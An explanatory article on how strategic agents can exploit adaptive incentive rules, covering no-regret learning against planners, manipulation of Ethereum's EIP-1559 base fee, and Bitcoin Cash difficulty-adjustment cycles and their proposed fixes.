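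The guard doesn't know which copies are reliable, but each copy keeps a range of possible splits. The guard starts with the slowest copy and adds faster ones as long as all the ranges overlap, then uses a split from the overlap. The overlap always lies within the range of the fastest reliable copy, so the guard does at least as well as that copy. This protection increases the guard's loss from the thief's patience by a factor of the logarithm of the number of rounds. Haghtalab and colleagues leave open whether that factor is necessary. If the thief doesn't discount future rewards at all, no delay is long enough.

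The patience of AI agents mostly has to be inferred. An agent started for a single purchase and then shut down has no reason to sacrifice anything for later rounds. One that runs for months and remembers earlier dealings probably has a discount factor near 1. Haghtalab and colleagues motivate discounting by the chance that the agent leaves and another from the same population takes its place. If the replacement is a copy of the same model working for the same operator, the first agent's sacrifice may still benefit the operator, so the discount factor should be the operator's.

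The frequency of interaction probably has only a modest effect on the delay. Suppose an agent's horizon is one day. If it interacts with the designer once an hour, its horizon is 24 rounds, and the formula gives a delay of about 6 days for a bound of 0.05. If it interacts every second, or 3,600 times as often, the delay slightly more than doubles, to about 14 days. A designer could reasonably wait two weeks to change a fee, but probably not to respond to a security breach.

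Another approach limits the manipulation itself. In *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026), the designer estimates a hidden trait of the agent from noisy observations of its actions and puts the estimate into a published incentive formula. The agent knows the learning rule, but the sum of its squared departures from its best immediate action cannot exceed a manipulation budget. The paper proves that the designer's best achievable regret is on the order of this budget or the logarithm of the number of rounds, whichever is larger. With a budget of 1,000 over a million rounds, the designer loses on the order of 0.001 per round. If the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the loss per round does not shrink to zero.

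The proof uses the fact that if the designer learns accurately enough to tell two similar agents apart, one of them can gain by behaving like the other. Manipulation can also help the designer when the learning rule is biased, because an agent pushing the estimate in its preferred direction may partly cancel the bias, although a larger push does harm.

### Planning against a known learner

So far the designer has been learning while the agent plans. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much a planner can earn in a repeated game against an opponent that uses a low-regret learning algorithm. Neither player discounts future payoffs, and both move at the same time in each round.

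Under mild conditions on the game, the planner can secure roughly its Stackelberg value per round by playing its best commitment every round, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the learner's best. Any other response then gives the learner a lower payoff, so a learner with low regret can choose one in only a small fraction of the rounds. The planner doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner uses.

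Whether the planner can earn more depends on the learner's algorithm. A mean-based learner almost never plays an action whose total payoff so far is well behind another's. If an action trails by more than a small fraction of the number of rounds, the learner plays it with at most a small probability, and both the fraction and the probability shrink towards zero as the game gets longer. Many standard algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights. This algorithm raises the probability of actions that would have paid well in the past (Hartline, 2026, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*).

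A no-swap-regret learner meets a stricter standard. For each action the learner played, we calculate how much more it would have earned by playing the best single substitute in all the rounds where it played that action. Swap regret is the sum of these amounts over all its actions. A learner has no swap regret if its swap regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

The following game, adapted from Deng and colleagues, separates the two. In each cell, the planner's payoff comes first and the learner's second.

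| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the planner commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle, and the planner loses 2. If it commits to Bottom exactly half the time, the learner is willing to play Right, and the planner averages 0. The planner can't do better with any other commitment, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

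Now suppose the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, which is an idealised version of mean-based learning. Over 1,000 rounds, the planner plays Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times.

| Rounds | Planner | Learner | Planner's payoff per round | What Left, Middle and Right would have earned in total by the end of the phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
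| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 2 | −450, 0, 0 |

The planner earns 900, or 0.9 per round. Middle is the learner's best response in the last 450 rounds, but it fell so far behind in the first half of the game that it doesn't catch up until the end.

The learner earned 0 in total, and no single action played throughout would have earned more, so its regret, the usual measure of performance, is 0. Its swap regret is 450, because Middle would have earned 1 in each of the 450 rounds when the learner played Right. A no-swap-regret learner would have switched to Middle, and the planner would have lost 2 per round from then on.

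Deng and colleagues proved that no planner can earn significantly more than its Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner in any game. The same cap holds against every low-regret learner if the learner has only two actions, or if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

### The price of being hard to exploit

Low swap regret is also necessary for this protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that if an algorithm ever has a swap regret of R, there is a game in which a planner playing against it can earn R/2 more than the planner's total Stackelberg value. The game is constructed to exploit that algorithm and may not resemble a real market, but the result means that no weaker standard protects a learner in all games.

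Known methods can convert any low-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret, so in simple games this protection is fairly easy to obtain. It is harder to obtain when the learner has private information that changes from round to round, such as a buyer whose value for the item varies. Running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each possible value does not always protect the learner. Mansour and colleagues give a game in which a planner still beats its Stackelberg value against such a learner. They define a stronger standard, polytope swap regret, which limits the planner to its Stackelberg value. The running time of their algorithm depends on the number of complete strategies, meaning ways to assign one action to every possible value. With 3 actions and 10 values, there are 59,049 complete strategies.

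Mean-based learners have one advantage, in that a planner may find it hard to work out their payoffs. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) studies a planner that doesn't know the learner's payoffs and must discover its best commitment through play. In some games, this takes a manageable number of rounds against any no-swap-regret learner but exponentially many against a mean-based one. A mean-based learner responds to its whole history, so the planner may have to play for a very long time before a new commitment changes the response. The advantage disappears if the planner learns the payoffs some other way. For example, a platform that supplies its customers with bidding software knows the learning rule and may also see the goals that customers enter.

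### Computing the best plan

The 500-and-500 plan above was easy to find, but finding the best plan can be much harder. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan whose payoff against a mean-based learner is within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan's. This holds even if the planner knows the game and the learning rule exactly. Earlier work had proved this for multiplicative weights, with a planner that had to choose a single action each round. The new result covers a broad class of mean-based learners and lets the planner randomise.

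The proof turns a hard problem about networks into a game. The planner can profit from any point in the network by making one of the learner's actions look attractive, then collecting a payoff while the learner keeps playing it. But preparing one point also makes certain "alarm" actions attractive to the learner, which spoil the profit from neighbouring points. To earn the most, the planner must find a large set of points with no two connected, and the largest such set is hard to approximate even roughly.

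The result offers learners little protection. It concerns specially constructed games that get larger as the number of rounds grows, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether the difficulty remains after small random changes to the payoffs. The fixed amount in the proof is also at most 1/48 of the largest possible payoff per round, and a planner can harm the learner without coming that close to the optimum. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a planner can do well by simply playing its best response to the learner's current probabilities each round. Its total then falls short of the best plan's by no more than the learner's regret. But the planner also has little to gain, since the learner's regret limits how far any plan can exceed the Stackelberg value.

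### Either side can be the learner

These theorems hold regardless of which side sets the rules. If an agent uses a mean-based algorithm to respond to fees or audits, a designer that knows this may be able to extract more than it could with any fixed policy. If the designer uses such an algorithm to tune the fees or audits, the agent may be able to exploit the designer in the same way. Either side is exposed when the other can predict and influence its future behaviour.

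A designer that tunes its parameters with a no-swap-regret algorithm caps a patient agent at the agent's own Stackelberg value, but that value can be very high. For example, the buyer who values an item at 10 and refuses every price above 1 keeps 9 per round once the seller has learned to charge 1. The buyer has in effect moved first, and a better learning algorithm only brings the seller to its best response sooner. Delayed feedback can keep the designer in the first mover's position if the agent discounts the future.

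Moving first is often an advantage. Brown and colleagues studied pairs of players that both use no-swap-regret algorithms. They found that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium (a pair of fixed actions that neither player would want to change alone), at least one player could do significantly better by committing to its Stackelberg strategy instead. A designer can probably commit more easily than an agent, because it can publish its policy and bind itself to it by contract or in code. But if the designer publishes a tuning rule that closely follows the agent's behaviour, a patient agent can become the first mover by committing to a pattern of responses.

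## Ethereum's base fee

A designer that publishes a tuning rule has to convince participants that it will follow the rule. Ethereum, a public ledger maintained by thousands of independent computers, solves this problem in software. Each computer calculates the current transaction fee from the same formula and rejects any block of transactions that uses a different fee. Blockchains also use feedback to set mining difficulty and lending rates, but Ethereum's fee is an unusually clear case because it has both a proof that participants will behave honestly if those who assemble the blocks are myopic, and a published strategy for exploiting the fee when they are patient.

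### Blocks, gas and tips

Ethereum adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds. For each block, it draws a producer at random, and that producer alone decides which waiting transactions to include. Producers with more money on deposit (or, before 2022, more computing power) are drawn more often. Gas measures the work a transaction causes. A simple transfer uses 21,000 units of gas, and each block has a gas limit.

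Until August 2021, users bid a price per unit of gas, and the block producer kept the bids of the transactions it included. Bidding was difficult because the right bid depended on the best rival bid, which the user couldn't see. *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (Roughgarden, 2020) gives the example of a user who values a place in the block at 10. The user should bid 7.51 if the best rival bid is 7.50, but 6.01 if it is 6.

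Ethereum Improvement Proposal 1559 (EIP-1559) replaced this auction with a base fee that every transaction in a block must pay per unit of gas. Ethereum burns, or destroys, the base fee. Users can add a tip, which goes to the producer, and they set a cap on the total. If the base fee is 100, a user with a tip of 4 and a cap of 200 pays 104. A user with a tip of 10 and a cap of 105 pays 105, of which the producer gets 5.

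The base fee should be just high enough to match demand to capacity, but the ledger contains no trace of the users it priced out. A seller who sees no bids below its old reserve price has the same problem. EIP-1559 gets around it by making the maximum block size twice the target size, so that blocks above the target reveal excess demand. After each block, the fee changes as follows:

new fee = old fee × (1 + (1/8) × (block size − target) / target).

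A full block raises the base fee by 12.5%, an empty block lowers it by 12.5%, and a block of exactly the target size leaves it unchanged. Consecutive full blocks double the fee in under a minute and a half, which makes it expensive to keep flooding the network. Roughgarden estimates that an attacker starting from a very low fee could fill every block for five minutes for about 1.9 ether, Ethereum's currency, but that half an hour would cost about 275,000 ether.

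### What the proof covers

The second-price auction, the textbook remedy for difficult bidding, needs an auctioneer who doesn't cheat. Suppose a block has room for three transactions, the top bids are 10, 8 and 3, and everyone included pays the lowest included bid. An honest producer earns 3 × 3 = 9. If it replaces the third transaction with a fake one of its own with a bid of 8, it earns 2 × 8 = 16 from the other two, and nobody can tell that the replacement is fake.

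Roughgarden proved that the base fee removes this temptation for a myopic producer. Earlier blocks determine the base fee, so the producer of the current block can't change it. A fake transaction costs the producer the base fee, which Ethereum burns, and brings in nothing. Among real transactions, the producer earns the most by choosing the set with the highest total tips after costs, which is the choice the protocol prescribes.

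Users also have a simple strategy, which is to set their cap to what the transaction is worth to them and their tip to the producer's small cost of including it. This is each user's best choice if the others do the same, provided everyone willing to pay the base fee fits into a full-sized block. After a sudden rise in demand they may not fit, and users then have to outbid one another with tips, as in the old auction. In one of Roughgarden's examples, demand more than doubles at once, and the fee takes five blocks to catch up.

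These guarantees hold for any formula that computes the base fee from past blocks, so they are robust but give the designer no basis for choosing one. Roughgarden called the update rule "somewhat arbitrary" and recommended adjusting it with experience. The proof therefore covers the payments within a block, which are derived analytically, but not the adaptive rule that updates the base fee.

### Why Ethereum burns the fee

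The base fee only works if it is burned. Suppose the fee is 100, a user values a transaction at 60, and the producer has room to spare in the block. If producers kept the base fee, this user could pay 100 on the ledger and get 50 back privately. Both would gain, and the base fee would no longer keep anyone out. The real price would be whatever the two agreed on, as in the old auction. With burning, the producer would have to pay the refund from its own funds.

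Burning only part of the fee would change its size but not how it works. If Ethereum burned half, producers could refund the other half, and the fee would settle at about twice its former level. Burning the bids of the old auction would fail too, because users would bid zero on the ledger and pay the producer privately. Roughgarden (2021), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, therefore treats the reserve price and the burning as inseparable. Instead of being burned, the fee could go to the producers of later blocks, since the incentives within a block only require that its own producer doesn't receive it.

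### An empty block now, larger tips later

A patient producer can influence the fee in later blocks. Roughgarden considered a single producer, or a cartel, that controls every block. It could publish empty blocks until the fee was close to zero (35 empty blocks reduce a fee of 100 to below 1), then publish blocks of the target size forever to keep it there. Users would still compete for space, but their money would go to the cartel as tips. Roughgarden thought such a cartel would be fragile, because each member could earn more by filling its own blocks while the others held back.

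*Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (Azouvi, Goren and colleagues, 2023) describes a strategy that needs neither a cartel nor a majority. Suppose demand is steady, the base fee is 100 and the usual tip is 4. If we count a target-sized block as one unit of gas, an honest producer earns 4 per block.

1. The producer publishes an empty block and earns nothing. The base fee falls to 87.5.
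2. If the draw picks the same producer again, it publishes a block of only the target size. More users now want to get in than it will accept, so they offer larger tips.
3. Users who previously paid 104 in total now pay 102. Of this, Ethereum burns 87.5 and the producer keeps 14.5.
4. The target-sized block leaves the fee at 87.5, so the producer earns 14.5 again in every further block until the draw picks someone else.

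A producer with a share p of the draws publishes a proportion p of its blocks directly after another of its own. If it attacks, it earns 14.5 in those blocks and nothing in the rest, an average of 14.5p, compared with 4 for honesty. In general, let e be the usual tip, f the step size, b the base fee and a the part of the tip that users keep for themselves. The paper's Theorem 1 states that the attack pays on average if

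p > e / (f b + (1 − a) e).

With f = 1/8, e/b = 1/25 and a = 0.5, the threshold is 27.6%. A producer with 30% of the draws would earn about 9% more in tips by attacking, and one with 40% would earn 45% more. Azouvi and colleagues note that one entity held over 30% of Ethereum's deposits in 2023.

Some of their assumptions work against the attacker. The users shut out by the empty block don't add to later demand, and the fee recovers fully before the attacker's next turn. But the attack only works if users notice the lower fee within seconds and raise their tips. If they all kept offering 4, the producer would lose the income from the empty block and gain nothing. Reacting that fast would be hard for a person, but not for a software agent that watches every block. Users who don't raise their tips in time go to the back of the queue, which hurts the people the simple bidding strategy was meant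 to help.

### Knowing whose turn is next

The threshold assumes that the producer doesn't know who will publish the next block. But as Azouvi and colleagues point out, Ethereum's producers have known their turns 32 to 62 blocks ahead since the network stopped relying on computing power in 2022. A producer can therefore wait to attack until it is certain to have two blocks in a row. Its share then determines how often it can attack, but no longer whether the attack is profitable. That depends on the tip, as the following figures show for a base fee of 100 and users who keep half the usual tip.

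| Usual tip | Share needed if the next producer is unknown | Honest income from two known blocks in a row | Income if the first is left empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 2 | 13 |
| 4 | 27.6% | 8 | 14.5 |
| 8 | 48.5% | 16 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 57.1% | 20 | 17.5 |

The attack is thus most profitable when tips are small compared with the base fee. EIP-1559 is designed to keep tips small, since under its simple bidding strategy users tip only enough to cover the producer's cost.

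Other producers may prolong the attack. When the fee has been lowered, a small producer does best to fill its block and collect the extra tips, which pushes the fee back up. A larger one may prefer to publish a target-sized block and keep the fee low for its own next turn, which it can do without communicating with the attacker. How large it must be depends on how much more it could earn now from a full block. If a full block would bring in 20% more than a target-sized one, Theorem 2 gives a threshold of 21.6% of the draws in the example above. By Theorem 3, a producer with more than 26.7% profits from starting its own attacks if it knows that a rival with 30% will help keep the fee low. If a full block would bring in twice as much, the threshold for joining rises to 58%.

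Users can start the attack too. Any producer, however small, will leave a block empty for a bribe slightly above the tips it gives up (4 in the example). The user then saves nearly 12.5 per unit of gas in the next block, so the bribe is worthwhile for anyone who needs about a third of a target-sized block. The attack works only while other users are slow to raise their tips.

### Repairing the rule

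One fix is to halve the step to 1/16. This raises the threshold from 27.6% to 48.5%, but the fee then takes about twice as long to follow a real change in demand.

Averaging the sizes of the last few blocks makes the problem worse. With a two-block average, an empty block lowers the fee by only 1/16, but the fee stays down even if the next block is full, which gives the attacker another chance to profit. Delaying the fee's response would also make the problem worse, because a fee that reacted to each block ten blocks late would take ten blocks longer to recover. Delay protects a designer against an impatient agent, but producers hardly discount income that is a few minutes away.

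Azouvi and colleagues propose a weighted average in which each block counts for less than the one after it. If the weights halve with each step back, an empty block lowers the fee from 100 to 93.75, and a full block then brings it back to 96.7. The fee rises slightly more slowly under this rule, taking seven full blocks to double instead of six. In 10,000 simulations for each setting, they found that attacking became much less profitable, and unprofitable for some combinations of share and tip. If we apply the reasoning of Theorem 1 to the new rule, the threshold in the example rises from 27.6% to about 41%.

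The repair works less well against a producer that knows in advance which blocks it will produce. With two blocks in a row, the producer earns only slightly more by attacking (8.25) than by being honest (8). With three in a row, attacking still earns it 19.4 instead of 12.

The 2-to-1 ratio between maximum and target block size also gives some protection. One full block roughly cancels one empty block, so producers who together hold less than half of the draws can't push the fee down indefinitely if everyone else fills their blocks. Roughgarden calculated that with a ratio of 1.5, cancelling an empty block would take two full ones, so a cartel with 34% of the draws could push the fee down indefinitely.

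### A steady fee and unsteady blocks

Feedback can also make the fee oscillate when nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose many users all value gas at between 100 and 105. At a fee of 99, they all want to get in, so the block is full and the fee rises to 111.4. Now nobody will pay, so the next block is empty and the fee falls to 97.5. The block after that is full again. The right fee lies between 100 and 105, but each adjustment overshoots it.

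Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market*, worked out when this happens. In their model, the same number of new users arrives before each block, and users who don't get into the block leave. With steady demand, the fee always ends up within one step, or 12.5%, of the level that would produce target-sized blocks. Whether it settles at that level depends on the step size and on how much users differ.

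The fee provably converges if the step is below a limit that depends on the distribution of users' values. If just enough users arrive to fill a maximum-sized block and their values are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, any step up to 3/4 works. The limit shrinks as the values move closer together. For a step of 1/8, the fee is guaranteed to converge if the values extend at least about 7% to either side of their average.

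For any step size, Leonardos and colleagues construct a distribution of users' values that makes the fee chaotic, meaning that two nearly identical starting fees can lead to paths that repeatedly separate and come together again, so nobody can predict the fee far ahead. They prove this by finding a fee that rises twice in a row and then drops to its starting point or below. By Li and Yorke's 1975 theorem, a continuous rule that can produce this pattern also has cycles of every length and chaotic paths. More demand makes chaos more likely. With a step of 1/8 and values between 200 and 220, Leonardos and colleagues found chaos when the arriving users could fill five blocks, but not when they could fill two.

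People with different needs value a transaction differently, which steadies the base fee. But a thousand AI agents running the same model with the same instructions may all have nearly the same limit on the fee they will pay. They could make blocks swing between full and empty even if none of them behaves strategically.

Data from the first weeks after EIP-1559 took effect fit the theory fairly well. *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon* (Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) studied blocks from 3 to 23 August 2021. After the change, blocks averaged 52.3% of the maximum size, close to the 50% target. But about a quarter of them were more than 95% full, and block sizes swung between empty and full even in a calm stretch when the base fee was between 25 and 35 gwei (billionths of an ether).

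In the same month, the step also proved too small for a sudden rush of demand. When a set of digital collectibles went on sale, the average price users offered rose from 41 to 1,360 gwei within two blocks. At 12.5% per block, the base fee would need about 30 full blocks to rise that far. Until it caught up, block producers kept the difference. One earned 45.6 ether from a single block, compared with a normal amount of about 2.

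A fixed step of 1/8 was too large in calm periods and too small when demand surged, so Reijsbergen and colleagues proposed tuning the step. If the last eight blocks average less than 25% or more than 75% of the maximum size, the step grows by 0.025. Otherwise, it shrinks by 5%, down to a minimum of 0.0125. In their simulations, this cut the proportion of nearly full blocks from 23% to 5%.

They left the effect on strategic producers for later work, but Theorem 1 gives an indication. At the minimum step, the threshold in the example is above 100%, so no producer could profit from an empty block in a calm market. In the simulated rush, the step rose above 0.45, which would put the threshold at about 8.5%. This figure is only a rough guide because the theorem assumes steady demand, but an adaptive step evidently gives producers a second parameter to manipulate.

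### The rule since launch

Ethereum's later upgrades have kept the step of 1/8, while the maximum block size has grown from 30 million gas at launch to 60 million by the end of 2025. Developers planned to test 200 million as part of the next upgrade, Glamsterdam, but Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Hoodi Test, Pausing 200M Gas Aim* that they postponed the trial in October to investigate one of the upgrade's components. Brooks (2026) reports in *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Puts 15,000 Contracts at Risk* that the upgrade still had no launch date in late November, and that its changes to how Ethereum counts gas could affect up to 15,000 existing programs.

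Larger blocks probably make the empty-block attack less attractive. More capacity lowers the base fee, and if tips don't fall as much, they become larger relative to it. Once the usual tip exceeds a twelfth of the base fee, leaving the first of two known blocks empty is no longer profitable if users keep half the tip. The formula for this threshold doesn't include block size.

In 2024, Ethereum added a second fee, for blobs, which are bundles of data that other networks store on it temporarily. The blob fee is an exponential function of the total use above target so far. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's founder, had suggested this form to Roughgarden in 2020 for the base fee. Under the base fee's rule, an empty block followed by a full one leaves the fee 1.6% lower. The exponential form removes this drift because the fee depends only on the total use, not on how that use was spread over the blocks.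 An upgrade in December 2025 added a floor that ties the blob fee to the base fee.

It is not known whether producers have ever manipulated the base fee. Azouvi and colleagues derive the attack from a model and don't report an actual case. On the ledger, an attack would appear as an empty block followed by a target-sized block from the same producer with unusually high tips. But ordinary swings in block size also produce nearly empty blocks, so a single instance would prove little. A convincing test would check whether large producers leave blocks empty more often when they know they will produce the next one. Producers also have a reason not to attack, because leaving a block empty also gives up payments from users who want a particular position within it. Roughgarden cites evidence that such payments made up a growing share of fees.

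## Mining difficulty and lending rates set by feedback

To profit from Ethereum's base fee, a block producer must give something up in one block to earn more in the next. The miners of Bitcoin Cash, a digital currency that split from Bitcoin in August 2017, exploited a feedback rule without planning ahead. They moved their machines to whichever of the two currencies paid better at the time, and the rule's adjustments kept the pay rising and falling.

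### An emergency rule that made blocks cheap

In both currencies, a miner adds a block by solving a puzzle through trial and error, and receives a fixed number of new coins (12.5 in 2017) plus transaction fees. The difficulty is the average number of guesses a block takes. If it halves, every machine earns twice as many coins per hour, so the difficulty is the incentive parameter that determines whether mining is worthwhile.

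Bitcoin adjusts its mining difficulty to keep blocks ten minutes apart on average. The network has no direct count of the machines guessing, so it estimates their number from the speed of recent blocks. It adjusts the difficulty every 2,016 blocks, about every two weeks. If those blocks took only one week, the difficulty doubles. A single adjustment can change it by at most a factor of four.

This would have been too slow for Bitcoin Cash. It used the same puzzle as Bitcoin, so the same machines could work on either currency, and Bitcoin's coins were worth far more. With a twentieth of the computing power the difficulty was set for, 2,016 blocks would take 40 weeks. Bitcoin Cash Node's *UAHF Technical Specification* (2017) therefore added an emergency rule. If six blocks took 12 hours or more, instead of the intended one hour, the difficulty fell by 20%. The stated purpose was to keep the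 currency viable if computing power dropped abruptly.

The rule measured the 12 hours between medians of 11 consecutive timestamps, so it lagged about five blocks behind events. Suppose the difficulty is set for 24 units of computing power and 23 of them leave. Blocks now take four hours each, and the first cut comes after eight of them. Because of the lag, the cuts continue after blocks have sped up again. If blocks arrive evenly, the rule makes eleven cuts in a row, and after just under two days the difficulty is down to 8.6% of its old level. A machine that returns then earns almost twelve times as many coins as before the cuts.

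The difficulty could fall this quickly but could rise only at the regular adjustments, every 2,016 blocks. Miners who came back could therefore mine easy blocks for days and leave when the difficulty went up, and their departure started the next round of cuts.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Bitcoin vs. Bitcoin Cash*, traced these movements in mining data. During the bursts, Bitcoin Cash produced 2,016 blocks in three days instead of two weeks. Between bursts, a single block sometimes took about four hours. Bitcoin Cash ran thousands of blocks ahead of Bitcoin, so its reward per block was due to halve sooner.

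The slow periods were also a security risk. From 2 to 4 October 2017, only five miners were working, and two accounts produced about 70% of the blocks. Kwon and colleagues estimate that someone with 1–2% of the two currencies' combined computing power could have spent the same coins twice.

### Why a moving average produced daily cycles

In November 2017, Bitcoin Cash replaced the emergency rule with a moving average, which let the difficulty rise as readily as it fell. Bitcoin Cash Node's *November 13th Bitcoin Cash Hardfork Technical Details* (2017) defines the calculation. For every new block, the network divides the work done in roughly the last 144 blocks by the time they took, and multiplies the result by ten minutes. To limit sudden changes, it counts the time those blocks took as at least half a day and at most two days.

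Under the new rule, blocks took ten minutes on a daily average, so it worked by the usual measure. But *Unstable Throughput* (Ilie, Werner and colleagues, 2020) found that within each day, some hours had a great many blocks and others had none. The pattern repeated every 24 hours, which is how long 144 blocks should take.

The cause is that each block changes a moving average twice, once when it enters the window and again when it drops out. Suppose the 48 oldest blocks in the window took 5 minutes each and the other 96 took 12.5 minutes each, for a total of 24 hours. Over the next eight hours, 48 new blocks arrive exactly ten minutes apart and replace the fast ones. The total rises to 28 hours and the difficulty falls by about 14%, although computing power was already at the right level. Mining becomes more profitable, so miners move machines over from Bitcoin and produce another burst of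 fast blocks, a day after the last one. When that burst leaves the window a day later, it lowers the difficulty again, so the disturbance keeps repeating through positive feedback.

The average also reflects computing power from about half a day earlier, in the middle of the window, so miners who switch currencies have hours to collect blocks before the difficulty catches up. Bitcoin uses averages too, but Bitcoin Cash had only about 3% as much steady computing power, so the same switching miners affected it far more.

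Users suffered much of the harm. Blocks in a fast burst contain few transactions because hardly any have had time to accumulate, and people who pay during a slow period wait a long time for confirmation. Steady miners earned less than those who switched, which encouraged more of them to switch.

### The exponential filter

Ilie and colleagues estimate computing power without a window. They weight each past block's difficulty by e^(−a/S), where a is the block's age and S is the smoothing time, which sets how quickly old blocks lose weight. The estimate is the sum of these weighted difficulties divided by S. Multiplying it by T, the target time of ten minutes, gives the next difficulty.

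Suppose the latest block took a time t. All the older weights shrink by the same factor, e^(−t/S), so there is no need to recalculate the whole sum. The new difficulty is

new difficulty = old difficulty × (1 + T/S) × e^(−t/S).

This formula needs a small correction. If computing power is constant and blocks take ten minutes on average, the difficulty shouldn't drift up or down. That requires e^(T/S) in place of 1 + T/S, which is almost the same number when S is much longer than ten minutes. The rule then becomes

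new difficulty = old difficulty × e^((T − t)/S).

With the 12-hour smoothing time that Ilie and colleagues suggest, a 20-minute block lowers the difficulty by 1.4% and an hour-long block lowers it by 6.7%. After n blocks, the individual changes multiply to

difficulty = starting difficulty × e^((nT − time elapsed)/S).

The difficulty depends only on the number of blocks and the total time. If 144 blocks arrive in a day, the difficulty at the end of the day is the same whether they came evenly or all in the last hour. No block drops out of a window, so a burst of blocks yesterday can't cause another today. Ethereum's blob fee uses the same exponential form.

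Ilie and colleagues tested both rules in a simulation of 100,000 blocks with two groups of switching miners, each with four times the computing power of the loyal miners. One group moved in as soon as mining became 5% more profitable, and the other moved gradually. The average block time was close to 600 seconds under both rules (604.34 with the moving average and 599.97 with the filter). But the moving average reproduced the 24-hour cycle, and the filter did not. With the filter, fast hours tended to come immediately after slow ones, as they should when a rule corrects errors quickly.

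The filter also changes the incentive to lie about a block's date. Under the moving average, a miner who dated a block in the future lowered the difficulty for the next 144 blocks, so the other miners gained by accepting it. In the version by Ilie and colleagues, a false date makes only that block easier and raises the difficulty for the next miner, so the other miners have a reason to reject the block.

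### What Bitcoin Cash adopted

In November 2020, Bitcoin Cash switched to a rule called ASERT, which is essentially the same filter and which several people had arrived at independently. *2020-NOV-15 ASERT Difficulty Adjustment Algorithm (aserti3-2d)* (freetrader, Toomim and colleagues, 2020) specifies a timetable that allows ten minutes for each block since a fixed starting block. The difficulty doubles for every two days that the blocks are ahead of this timetable and halves for every two days they are behind. If computing power doubles permanently, blocks come too fast until they are two days ahead, and then return to one every ten minutes.

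Two days is a compromise. Block times vary widely even with constant computing power, because solving a puzzle is a matter of luck. A fast rule adjusts difficulty in response to that luck, while a slow one gives switching miners more time. The 12-hour smoothing time above would halve the difficulty after about 8 hours behind schedule, making it nearly six times as reactive as the two-day setting. Garay and Shen (2021), in *On Bitcoin Cash's Target Recalculation Functions*, recommend a slower setting of three days.

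Garay and Shen gave the first formal security proof for these rules, and found that ASERT handles large swings in computing power better than the moving average does. Using data from December 2020, they estimated that in each window of blocks, the block rate has less than a one in a trillion chance of leaving the range they call good. But that range allows blocks to come about 13 times too fast or too slowly. For the full security guarantee to hold with near certainty, the smoothing period would have to be on the order of years, which would make the rule useless for adjusting to miners who switch between currencies.

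Miners kept moving their computing power under the new rule. In December 2020, the highest daily average of computing power was 88% above the lowest, compared with 33% in a month of the previous summer under the old rule. Garay and Shen suspect the recent rule change and large price movements were responsible. The filter avoids turning each movement into a daily cycle, but it doesn't hold computing power steady.

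### Switching that survives a better rule

Miners still have a reason to switch between currencies under a better adjustment rule. Kwon and colleagues modelled many small miners who choose to stay with the more valuable currency, stay with the less valuable one, or switch whenever the difficulty makes it worthwhile. Some miners in the model support the less valuable currency regardless of profit. Unless these supporters have a large share of the computing power, there are two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the currencies coexist, and computing power divides in proportion to the value of their rewards. In the other, only the supporters keep mining the less valuable currency when its difficulty is high.

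Kwon and colleagues proved that both kinds of equilibrium exist whether the weaker currency adjusts its difficulty every 2,016 blocks or every block, as long as the stronger one adjusts slowly, as Bitcoin does. The adjustment rule can still influence which equilibrium the miners reach. Bitcoin Cash was losing its loyal miners under the emergency rule, but after November 2017 it moved close to coexistence. Kwon and colleagues attribute this partly to the inconvenience of having to switch by hand much more often to mine the easier blocks.

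A program of about 50 lines can compare Bitcoin with Bitcoin Cash and move a miner's machines to whichever is more profitable. In December 2018, a Bitcoin Cash coin was worth about 5% of a bitcoin, so its rewards could support roughly 5% of the combined computing power. If miners with more than that share switched automatically, they would take the easy Bitcoin Cash blocks and leave the hard ones to the loyal miners, who would then earn more on Bitcoin. The model therefore predicts that, if miners follow their incentives, automation by a small minority would drive loyal miners away. In 2021, however, Garay and Shen still put Bitcoin Cash at about 5% of Bitcoin's computing power.

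Miners can also exploit Bitcoin's own difficulty rule, and changing Bitcoin Cash cannot prevent this. A miner leaves Bitcoin for one two-week period, the difficulty drops at the next adjustment, and the miner returns when blocks are easier to mine. *Incentive Attacks in BTC* (Doger and Ulukus, 2025) shows that this raises the miner's income without an initial loss, by an amount proportional to its share of computing power. Miners who stay with Bitcoin gain just as much per unit of computing power in the short term, so they have little reason to object.

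*Bonded Mining* (Bissias, Thibodeau and Levine, 2019) proposes replacing feedback with commitments from miners. It compares existing rules to a thermostat, which can respond only after the temperature has changed. In the proposed scheme, each miner states how much computing power it will use for its next block and deposits a bond. The network sets the difficulty from the total of these commitments. A miner that uses 20% less power than promised loses 20% of its bond for that block if it reports the shortfall. If it lies, it risks losing the whole bond, because a statistical test compares its reports with the times of its own blocks.

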